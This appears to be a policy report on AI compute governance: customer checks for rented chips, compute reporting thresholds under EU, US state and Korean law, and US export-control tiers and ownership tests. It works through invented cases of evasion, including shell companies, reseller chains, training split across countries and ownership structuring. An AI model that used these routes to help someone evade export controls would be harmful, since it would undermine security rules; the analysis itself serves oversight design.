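An operator has to ask for a customer's full corporate structure, including where each parent company has its headquarters. Copying a bank's questionnaire would not be enough, because it is meant to identify beneficial owners, who are people, and the headquarters test concerns companies. Suppose the Chinese group in the invented case is publicly traded and no shareholder has 25%. A search for large shareholders would find nobody, although the Singapore subsidiary has a Chinese parent. The same search would flag the Singapore company owned by a founder from Shanghai, even though the headquarters test does not cover that company.

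### Two middlemen and a shell company

Suppose the Chinese group wants to hide its rental. It has a Singapore resident register a shell company, which has no staff or business of its own. The shell company rents the 4,000 H100s from the Singapore reseller. The reseller gets them from a Japanese wholesaler, which rents them from the Malaysian operator.

| Company | Customer on paper | What it can normally see | What it would have to ask |
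|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator | Japanese wholesaler | Wholesaler's account and payments; number and type of chips, how they are connected, hours of use | Who rents from the wholesaler, and who rents from them |
| Japanese wholesaler | Singapore reseller | Reseller's account and payments; size and length of the order | Who the reseller's customers are |
| Singapore reseller | Shell company | Shell's registration papers, named owner, payments and probably login addresses | Who gives the named owner money and instructions |

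The operator has the best view of the machines. For example, it might see 4,000 connected chips running day and night for three months, which closely resembles a training run. Egan and Heim suggest that the type of cluster, its network and the pattern of chip-hours could help providers recognize training without reading a customer's code or data. These signs aren't conclusive, because running a finished model for many users can also take a large cluster. Some providers offer "confidential" computing, which is designed so that even the provider cannot see the customer's data.

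The Singapore reseller has the best view of the customer, but the papers it receives may not help. They may all be genuine, since the resident formally owns 100% of the shell. Login addresses may not help either if the engineers work from Singapore or route their connections through it.

The money is more revealing, because the rental would cost about $17 million even at $2 per chip-hour, and a new company with no employees and no sales should have trouble explaining where it got that much. This is a good reason to ask for the source of payment, as the 2024 proposal would require, and not only for a working credit card or bank account. But the reseller loses a large contract if it asks and gets a bad answer, and the companies above it in the chain may never learn that the source of the money was in question.

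The 2024 proposal would not have covered this chain, because the Malaysian operator is not an American company. If an American company had run the data center, it would have had to make the Japanese wholesaler check its customers. The Singapore reseller might not have had to do the same. In explaining the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security described a foreign reseller as someone with an account at an American provider, and the Singapore company's account is with the wholesaler. The checks could therefore have stopped once the wholesaler had identified the Singapore reseller, two steps short of the Chinese group.

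An American provider's subsidiary would not have counted as an American provider if it was registered abroad. Companies that commented on an earlier notice had asked the government to leave such subsidiaries out. The exclusion would have mattered a good deal, since a global cloud company may well serve Asian customers through an Asian subsidiary.

The remote access rule covers the whole chain in principle, because it includes indirect access and applies to foreign operators. Its weakness is that only the last reseller in the chain may know who the final user is. The Malaysian operator can reduce this risk by using its contract with the wholesaler. It could require the names and ultimate parent companies of all customers above a certain size, make each reseller impose the same terms on the next, and reserve the right to disconnect anyone who refuses. An operator that rents out 4,000 connected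 chips without asking about the final user would struggle to claim that it had been diligent.

### Are the checks worth the trouble?

Checks on large customers look cheap. Spending $50,000 to investigate the shell company would add about 0.3% to the cost of a $17 million contract. Checking every customer could be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They argued that their scheme would cost little because it covered few customers, but that argument does not apply to the 2024 proposal.

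Commenters told the Commerce Department in 2021 that providers normally required an email address and a payment method, but collected no uniform set of other data. The department's 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep a file on every foreign customer. The trade association i2Coalition (2024) objected that the proposal lacked adequate standards for compliance programs and did not account for how little access some providers have to customer information. The second objection is fair for providers that sell through resellers. It also supports putting duties on the resellers, since someone in the chain does have the information.

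The effect on privacy depends on what a provider must collect. A company's registration papers reveal little that its bank doesn't already know. Details of a training run are more sensitive because they could help a competitor, and the provider often doesn't have them. Allison and Triolo expect that providers would have to rely on customers' own accounts of their safety tests and past security breaches. This would make honest customers disclose trade secrets without stopping a customer with something to hide from lying.

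Governments can also find new uses for KYC files. Banks' KYC rules exist to combat financial crime, but FinCEN's November 2026 proposal would confirm that banks may ask about immigration status when other risk factors justify it. The law firm WilmerHale warns that future administrations may examine whether banks passed on information to help immigration enforcement. A foreign AI company therefore has some reason to wonder whether the US government would use a list of its training runs for other purposes.

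Allied governments had similar worries about the 2024 proposal. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that such rules threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo compare the likely reaction with the anger in France over the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that helps American courts obtain data stored abroad.

American providers feared that foreign customers would move to competitors elsewhere. The fear was reasonable because the rule applied only to American companies and their resellers, so a French start-up could have avoided the paperwork by choosing a French cloud. For Chinese customers, this concern has been weaker since November 2026, because foreign operators with advanced American chips have to investigate them too. Those customers can still look for an operator that investigates badly.

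The case for checking large customers therefore seems strong, even though the checks will miss some well-financed front companies. Without them, the remote access rule would depend on operators happening to learn who their customers were. Preventing dangerous AI training is a poor reason to collect so much information about small accounts, even if it helps to fight hackers.

To make reporting more acceptable abroad, Allison and Triolo suggest that AI developers report large training runs to their own governments, which would exchange selected information under agreed rules. Cloud providers would only confirm that a customer had filed its report. In the invented case, the subsidiary would report to Singapore, and the Malaysian operator would ask for proof before switching on the chips. The US government would no longer receive the details directly, which should please other governments. But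 a shell company could file a false report as easily as a false registration, and Singapore and Malaysia would both have to join the arrangement.

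## Which reporting threshold applies when a training run crosses borders?

Some developers already have to tell a government about their large models, whatever their cloud provider asks of them. The European Union imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. California and South Korea set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 1, 2027. Several of these laws can apply to the same training run because they depend on where a developer sells its model or does business, and hardly at all on where the chips are.

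The training run in the invented case used about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so it passes the EU's threshold and none of the others.

### Who must report, and when

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company responsible must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these duties. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

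A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. The amendments of July 2026 kept that deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks start then, so the developer may have to notify the Commission months before the model exists. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

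The duty falls on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. For a consortium, that is usually the coordinator. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. In the invented case, the Singapore subsidiary should notify the Commission before the Malaysian chips are used. If the Chinese parent sold the model under its own brand, the parent would be the provider instead. The operator and the reseller would not have to report either way.

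Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company has good reason to worry about these powers if it has many European customers, and very little if it has none.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists the law's four main duties: publish a safety framework, post a report before offering a new model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The framework and the risk assessments are required only of "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates', exceeds $500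 million. A company becomes a frontier developer under the law when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, but it does not have to announce the run.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a regulatory template. The main new requirement in Illinois is an annual independent audit for large developers, starting in 2028.

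South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 22, 2026. Operators of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP may have to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report on what they have done (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026). The Act also applies outside the country (Moore, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). Foreign developers can expect lenient treatment for now, since the government promised flexible enforcement and a temporary suspension of fines (Yoo, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, 2025).

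| Law | Threshold | What triggers the duty | Who reports to whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Expected or actual training compute, for a model meant for the EU market | Provider to the European Commission | Within two weeks, possibly before training starts |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Release, internal use or an incident | Developer to the public and the Office of Emergency Services | Report at release; internal-use risk summaries normally every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
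| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10^26 operations | Development, deployment or operation in New York | Developer to the public and the state | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | 10^26 operations | Much as in California, plus the audit | Large developer to the public, the emergency management agency and the attorney general | Audit once a year from 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Supply of a high-performance system | Operator to the science ministry | Over the system's life |

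Only the EU requires developers to give advance notice of a training run. The other laws mostly require documents about models that already exist.

No federal law in the United States sets a reporting threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After the November elections, Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicted that the patchwork of state laws would last, but that a federal standard had become more likely.

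Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which is no longer in force, required companies to tell the federal government about models they were training with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. They had to describe their training plans, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. Under a second threshold, anyone who acquired a cluster in one data center capable of 10^20 operations per second, with fast enough internal connections, had to report its existence, location and computing power.

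About 50,500 H100s working at 8 bits would reach 10^20 operations per second, more than 60 times the capacity at which the remote access rule now starts to require a license. The order's revocation in January 2025 ended the only one of these reporting duties under which a government learned where the chips were.

### Why the location of the chips hardly matters

Legislators use training compute as a sign that a model may be powerful, and a computing operation adds as much to a model's abilities in Malaysia as in Virginia. Developers could also easily avoid a threshold that applied only to local chips by renting chips elsewhere. The AI Act therefore works like European rules on toys or machinery, which hold manufacturers to the same standards wherever their factories are.

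The drawback is that a government may learn nothing about a large training run on its own territory. Suppose the Singapore subsidiary moves its training run to Sweden and gives the finished model to its Chinese parent, which offers it only in China. On the Commission's reading, the model has no provider because nobody has put it on the EU market, so nobody has to notify the Commission. If the same model were trained in Malaysia and sold to a single customer in Lyon, its provider would have to notify the Commission.

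The Commission has addressed one way around this, in which a developer sells its model to a company outside the EU and that company builds it into a product sold in the EU. The original developer counts as the model's provider unless it clearly ruled out use in the EU. If it did, the company that brought the model into the EU takes on the provider's duties.

Models that a company keeps for itself are harder to classify. Under the guidelines, a model counts as on the EU market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that checks loan applications from Germans would probably count, but one that only helps engineers in San Francisco design the next model probably would not.

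Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that such models are outside the Act. Her example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found that a research model it had never released had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. The case shows why selling a model is a poor test of whether it can affect outsiders.

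The California Legislature's *SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models* covers part of this gap by requiring large developers in the state to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. It does not cover the invented case, because the training run is only a quarter of California's threshold. If the subsidiary kept its model out of the EU, it might not have to report the model to anyone, since neither Singapore nor Malaysia appears to have a compute threshold of its own.

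Where a model is trained generally doesn't affect whether a reporting threshold applies, but New York is a partial exception. The RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", so a foreign company that trained a large enough model on rented chips near Buffalo might be covered even if it had no customers in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that California's SB 53 has no such clause, and suggests that the clause may help New York in court because the US Constitution limits how far a state can burden trade beyond its borders. A Singapore developer with no Californian business could argue that SB 53 exceeds that limit.

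### What counts as training compute

A developer has to know which operations to count before it can tell whether it has passed a threshold. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, from the first large training run to later fine-tuning, and to count every operation equally whatever its precision. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used nearly 1.2 × 10^25.

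Synthetic data, which developers generate with AI models and then use for training, can add a lot to the compute total. If the data is not public, the developer must count the compute used to generate it, including for samples it discarded, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100. The developer can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training a "teacher" model whose answers it copies.

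This has a strange result when a model is distilled across borders. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, the compute used to train Fable would not count toward Kimi's total. But the compute used to generate the answers apparently would, even though Anthropic's providers ran the chips and Moonshot could only guess how much compute they used.

The American state laws count the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. They do not mention synthetic data, so the same model can have a higher compute total under EU rules than under California's. New York also dropped an earlier provision on distilled models, according to MultiState.

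When a second company modifies a model, the Commission normally treats that company as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Suppose a Japanese company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a Korean company then modifies it for its own purposes. The Korean company would normally count as a new provider only if it used more than about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

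If the Korean company adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP, it becomes the provider of a model with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and has to notify the Commission before selling that model in Europe. If it adds only 2.5 × 10^24, the total is still above 10^25, but nobody seems to have a duty to report, because the Korean company is below the one-third mark and the Japanese company's own model never reached the threshold. If the Korean company had done the same work on behalf of the Japanese one, all the compute would belong to a single model and the Japanese company would have to report it. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that somebody is responsible when the Korean company works on its own behalf.

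The rule is looser still for very large models. A company that starts from a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP can normally add up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold for an entire model, without becoming a provider. But if it cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the limit drops to a third of 10^25 FLOP. Companies that modify other people's large models therefore have an incentive to find out how much compute was used to train them.

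### A year on 760 chips

The EU's threshold is much closer to the limit in the US remote access rule than the two numbers suggest. That limit, as calculated earlier, is about 760 H100s. The Commission's formula for training compute is the same as the one Avellar and Grunewald use. For 760 H100s that work at 16 bits and 40% utilization for a year, it gives:

760 chips × 31.5 million seconds × 989.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

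A customer small enough to need no US license can thus come within about 5% of the EU's reporting threshold in a year. This estimate depends a good deal on the assumed utilization and numerical precision. The Commission's worked examples assume 50% utilization, and many developers now do part of their training at 8-bit precision, which doubles the speed.

| How the 760 H100s run | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
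|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, 40% utilization | 385 days | 10.5 years |
| 16 bits, 50% utilization | 308 days | 8.4 years |
| 8 bits, 40% utilization | 192 days | 5.3 years |

So a Chinese company could rent about 750 H100s in Japan without a license and, within seven months, train a model that the EU presumes to pose a systemic risk. The US government would have no reason to hear about it. Conversely, a company that rents 10,000 H100s for ten days has 13 times the capacity that requires a license, but at 16 bits and 40% utilization it uses only about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold.

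### Training at several sites

A developer can also split a training run across small clusters in different countries. In ordinary training, though, each chip works on its own batch of data, and all the chips combine their results after each step, which may last only a few seconds. Between distant data centers, exchanging the results would take longer than the calculation.

Low-communication methods make this exchange less frequent. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The sites then share how their copies have changed, average the changes, update the common model and start again. In DeepMind's experiments, training across eight groups of chips worked as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. However, the models were tiny by current standards, with at most 400 million parameters.

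Others have since trained much larger models this way. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The run took 42 days, so at $2 per chip-hour the chips would have cost at most about $230,000. In March 2026 a group working over the ordinary internet finished Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training data. The Commission gives a simple approximation for models of this type, in which training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

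6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

That much compute would cost roughly $700,000 on H100s at the same price and 40% utilization. It is only about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a two-hundredth of the American one, so these projects do not yet show that anyone can train a frontier model over the internet. Large companies have trained much larger models across data centers using private high-speed links. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model in several data centers in 2023, but it owned both the data centers and the network, so it was clearly the responsible party.

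Suppose a developer uses such a method to get around the remote access rule, with 750 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites in ten countries. The chips at each site would have 60 terabytes of memory, more than enough to train a model with a trillion parameters, which takes around 16. In 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, each site would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 2.3 × 10^25. The ten sites would need about 13 months to reach 10^26, plus any time added by the method's lower efficiency.

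The EU's rules cover cross-border training runs in principle, because the model provider must add up the compute from all its sites. The operators cannot check that total, and they cannot tell whether the large file the provider occasionally sends is part of a training run or a backup. A host state that asked its own operator for records would find less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. If the provider does not report the run, finding the model would require combining invoices from ten countries, and no authority has the power to collect them all.

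### Is training compute worth counting?

Critics have objected to compute thresholds since California debated an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. They worry that a fixed threshold becomes obsolete because it covers routine models but misses smaller ones that reach concerning abilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Both problems have appeared in the EU. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). DeepSeek-V3, however, fell below the threshold despite its high standing among open models at the time. It activates 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

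The usual reply is that a threshold is only a first filter. A regulator cannot test every model, and nobody can test a model before it is trained, but a developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts. Sexton (2026) calls training compute a workable proxy in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, but argues that definitions should follow what models can do. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy. EU law allows mistakes to be corrected in both directions, since a provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP that is as capable as those above it. The American state laws have no comparable way to cover a small but dangerous model.

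The reply is only partly convincing, because the Commission can correct a wrong classification only if it knows that the model exists. It would have known about DeepSeek-V3 because DeepSeek released it publicly, but it would probably not know about an equally capable model that a company trained in three countries and used only at its own offices.

Most of the pressure on the EU is to raise its threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the number without new legislation, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. Moving to 10^26 would bring the EU into line with California and South Korea and spare the developers of many unremarkable models the paperwork. The developer in the invented case would also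 no longer have to notify any government, even if it sold the model all over Europe.

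## How do country tiers treat a company or data center with several nationalities?

Reporting thresholds mostly ignore where the chips are, but US export rules consider both the country a chip is going to and the country where the company receiving it is headquartered. The two criteria can lead to different treatment. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the fullest attempt so far to rank countries for chip exports. It would have set different conditions for an Emirati company building a data center in France and a French company building one in Abu Dhabi, although both projects involve the same two countries.

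### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) started from a license requirement for exporting advanced chips to any country. The bureau thought that even exports to a trusted company in an allied country carried some risk of theft or diversion. But it also expected American developers to need large clusters abroad, and it wanted foreign companies to have enough computing power to find uses for AI that American companies would miss. The rule therefore relaxed the requirement by different amounts for different countries.

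Eighteen partners, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, were to get chips almost freely. At the other end were Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5, whose applications BIS would normally refuse. Everyone else fell in between, from India and Switzerland to Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Each of these countries had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027:

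790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

Malaysia's allocation for all three years was equivalent to fewer than 20,000 Blackwell chips, and Aolani's plan for ByteDance alone would have needed nearly twice that. A government could double its country's allocation by signing a security agreement with the United States. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer per year did not count toward the allocation, so 30 small buyers could together have imported more than the three-year allocation in a single year.

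A company's headquarters mattered as well as the chips' location, with the ultimate parent's headquarters counting too.

| Headquarters of the chip owner and its parent | Chips going to one of the 18 partners | Chips going to a middle-group country |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 18 partners | Generally no license | License within the country's allocation, or special status |
| Middle-group country | License or special status | License within the country's allocation, or special status |
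| D:5 country or Macau | Normally refused | Normally refused |

So the best treatment required both a favored owner and a favored location. The Emirati company's nationality would still have counted against it if it had built in France, and the French company would have lost most of the benefit of its nationality by building in Abu Dhabi.

### Validated end users

The special status in the table was "validated end user", given to a company BIS approves in advance so that its suppliers do not need a license for every shipment. BIS opened the program to data centers in 2024. The AI Diffusion Rule then split it into a "universal" status, for companies from the United States and the 18 partners, and a "national" status, for companies from anywhere except Macau and D:5 countries.

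Both required costly security measures. In its public answers about the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions checks on staff, suppliers and ownership, and compliance with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data.

A company with universal status could build in many countries, but it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the 18 partners, and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. Such a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's whole allocation. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. National status applied to one host country at a time, and its limit there rose to about 320,000 H100s.

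Chips belonging to validated companies did not use up the host country's allocation. In its answers, BIS gives the example of a "company ABC" whose licensed chips count against the country's allocation until the company becomes a national validated end user and has its own. The country limit would thus have most constrained local firms that were too large for the small-order exemption and could not afford the security requirements.

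BIS wanted the owner of the chips to apply, even if other companies ran the building or used the machines, and it could ask the owner for written assurances from those companies. This gave BIS a single applicant, but a data center could still fall under several sets of limits. If Oracle's chips stood beside a Malaysian company's, Oracle's would count toward its worldwide percentages and the Malaysian company's toward a national limit, even if the same guards protected both.

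Tying the limits to owners also did little to stop one user from accumulating capacity. Three American cloud companies with a million H100s each could have put 70,000 apiece in Malaysia and rented all 210,000 to OpenAI. Each company would have stayed within its 7% limit, and the percentage limits would not have applied to OpenAI as a tenant. This was a serious weakness in a rule meant to keep the largest training clusters in trusted places, although the security conditions would still have applied.

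### Objections and withdrawal

Nvidia and Oracle criticized the rule as soon as it appeared, arguing that it would give foreign markets to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft later made a narrower objection. It asked the government to drop the numerical limits on the middle group of countries but keep the security standards, which were the part of the rule most directly concerned with diversion. The threat from Chinese suppliers was more distant than the companies suggested, because China was itself short of advanced chips, but a country choosing infrastructure for the next decade had reason to consider future supply too.

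Allied governments objected to the ranking itself. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners, so a German company could have filled a data center with chips in Germany without a license, but not one across the border in Poland. The EU is a single market, but the rule would have given companies a reason to choose sites within it based on each country's tier. Two European commissioners protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

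BIS dropped the rule two days before most companies had to comply, objecting that its predecessors had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. The unenforced text remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

The formal rescission of November 2026 removed the worldwide license requirement and the country allocations. The same rule restored an older license requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, three overlapping lists that include the Gulf states. Shipments to countries such as Switzerland, India and Poland, which had been in the capped middle group, now need no license unless something about the recipient or the use requires one.

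### Deals, packages and five named countries

The Trump administration negotiated with individual governments instead of using general tiers. It announced AI partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia during the President's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized chip exports to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Each could receive up to the equivalent of 35,000 Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

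At 40,000 TPP per chip, G42's share alone is 1.4 billion TPP, about 1.8 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to the whole UAE for three years. G42 might have obtained more under the old rule by winning national status. The rule published its limits and criteria in advance, whereas under the Gulf arrangements other governments have to guess what they must offer to get similar terms. A negotiated license can suit a complicated project better than a tier, because officials can write conditions for the actual owner, operator and tenants. But outsiders cannot easily check whether two similar projects got similar treatment.

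The American AI exports program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, classifies projects by the origin of their technology. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data center equipment, models, security and applications for foreign buyers, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. In each proposal, the companies must state who will build, own and operate the data centers, which ordinary chip licensing often doesn't reveal at the start. The program does not exempt anyone from export controls, so one part of the government may promote a package for Malaysia while another decides whether to license it.

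In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a license requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The listing affects chipmaking as well as data centers, because a foundry making chips for a designer in one of these countries now has fewer ways to show that a powerful chip is not a controlled AI chip.

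Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if certain reports are filed. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file them. If a Taiwanese server maker ships chips to an American operator in Johor and doesn't report them, the shipment may therefore lose its exemption even though the operator did nothing wrong. § 744.24 also still applies, so an American owner needs a license if it plans to rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

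The exemption depends on who the "ultimate consignee" or "end user" is, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, which creates a problem when an American company rents chips from a local one. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 10,000 chips and leases them all to Microsoft. BIS reasoned in its 2009 opinion on cloud computing that a tenant does not receive the hardware, which suggests that the Malaysian owner is the end user and needs a license, even though in everyday language the end user is Microsoft. If Microsoft bought the same chips and put them in the same building, the supplier would only have to file a report. The rule gives American tenants a reason to own their chips abroad and local operators a reason to find an American buyer for their company.

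Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, told its data center operators in mid-November to comply with the new US chip rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two weeks later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). Malaysia can choose its investors but cannot oblige Nvidia to supply them, so Anwar's distinction will have little effect on advanced chips unless Washington agrees to it.

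Singapore's response was milder. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the country does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, wanted "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. That resembles the idea behind validated end users, in which a company earns better treatment through its own conduct. The current exemption depends on nationality instead, so American operators qualify even if they are careless, and Singaporean operators have no way to earn it.

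### A subsidiary, a joint venture and a fund

Both the five-country exemption and the controls on Chinese companies depend on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. An ordinary subsidiary counts as Chinese if its parent does. Intermediate holding companies and the place of registration make no difference. Alibaba is registered in the Cayman Islands, but the rules treat it as Chinese because it runs its business from Hangzhou.

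The "or" in the test means a company can have two nationalities at once. A subsidiary with headquarters in California and a parent in Shanghai is American under a literal reading of the five-country exemption, and Chinese under the controls on D:5 companies. If it wanted to send chips to Thailand, it would be exempt from the license requirement based on destination but would still need a license because of its parent. The stricter rule applies, which is sensible, but this results from overlapping requirements rather than a rule about which nationality prevails.

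An equal joint venture is harder to classify. Suppose an American cloud company and a Malaysian utility each own half of a new company headquartered in Kuala Lumpur. If an ultimate parent must control a company, neither partner qualifies, so the venture counts as Malaysian and needs a license for its chips. If each 50% owner counts as a parent, the venture is also American, and its suppliers only have to report.

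If the venture were instead in Tokyo and its partners were a Japanese company and a Chinese one, it would have no Chinese parent under the first reading and would need no license. Under the second reading, it would need one. No single definition is therefore strict in both cases, because the reading that denies the exemption to the American partner's venture also frees the Chinese partner's venture from the license requirement. BIS could solve this by counting every half-owner as a parent when it applies a restriction, but requiring a sole American parent for the exemption. Until BIS explains its position, a cautious exporter will probably apply for a license in both cases.

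One partner can control a venture even when the shares are equal. If the Malaysian utility can appoint a chair with a casting vote, it may be the parent despite owning only half. The partners could then change the venture's nationality by rewriting the shareholder agreement, without moving any money or chips.

In May 2025 the Emirati investor MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the French developer Mistral AI and Nvidia announced a joint venture for an AI campus near Paris. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the treatment of the venture's chips could have depended on how much control MGX had. Since the rule was rescinded, MGX's control matters much less, because chips sent to France do not require a license just because of their destination or Emirati ownership.

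A fund separates ownership from control almost completely. For example, a fund's managers might work in New York and own 1% of it, while an Emirati state investor owns 40%, American pension funds own 30%, and two Chinese state companies together own 29%. The managers choose what to buy and appoint the directors of the fund's data center company. If control determines the ultimate parent, that company is American even though Americans own less than a third of it, and its data center in Thailand would qualify for the exemption. By the same test, the company would be Chinese if the managers worked in Shanghai, even if all the money came from American pension funds.

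That result is easier to defend than it looks, because an ordinary investor in a fund receives profits and cannot log in to the chips. But large investors often negotiate extra rights. If the two Chinese companies could replace the managers, they might count as having control. If a side agreement reserved part of the data center for their own use, the remote access rule would apply once the TPP they could use exceeded its threshold, whatever their stake in the fund.

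### The 50% affiliates rule

A percentage avoids some of these disputes. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the affiliates rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to companies they own. Under the rule, Entity List restrictions apply automatically to a company if listed companies own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly, separately or together (BIS, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) traces the rule's design to the Treasury Department's long-standing 50% rule for economic sanctions.

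The rule adds together the stakes of owners on the Entity List. If the two Chinese companies were on the list and held 25% each, the rule would restrict the fund even though its New York managers controlled it. It would also restrict an equal joint venture with one listed partner, because the threshold is at least 50%.

| Structure | Headquarters test | Affiliates rule, if in force |
|---|---|---|
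| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group that is not on the Entity List | Chinese | No restriction |
| Equal venture in Tokyo between a Japanese company and a listed Chinese one | Unclear | Restricted |
| New York fund in which two listed Chinese companies hold 25% each | American, if the managers control it | Restricted |
| Company in Japan half owned by Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singapore provider | Not Chinese on paper | Restricted |

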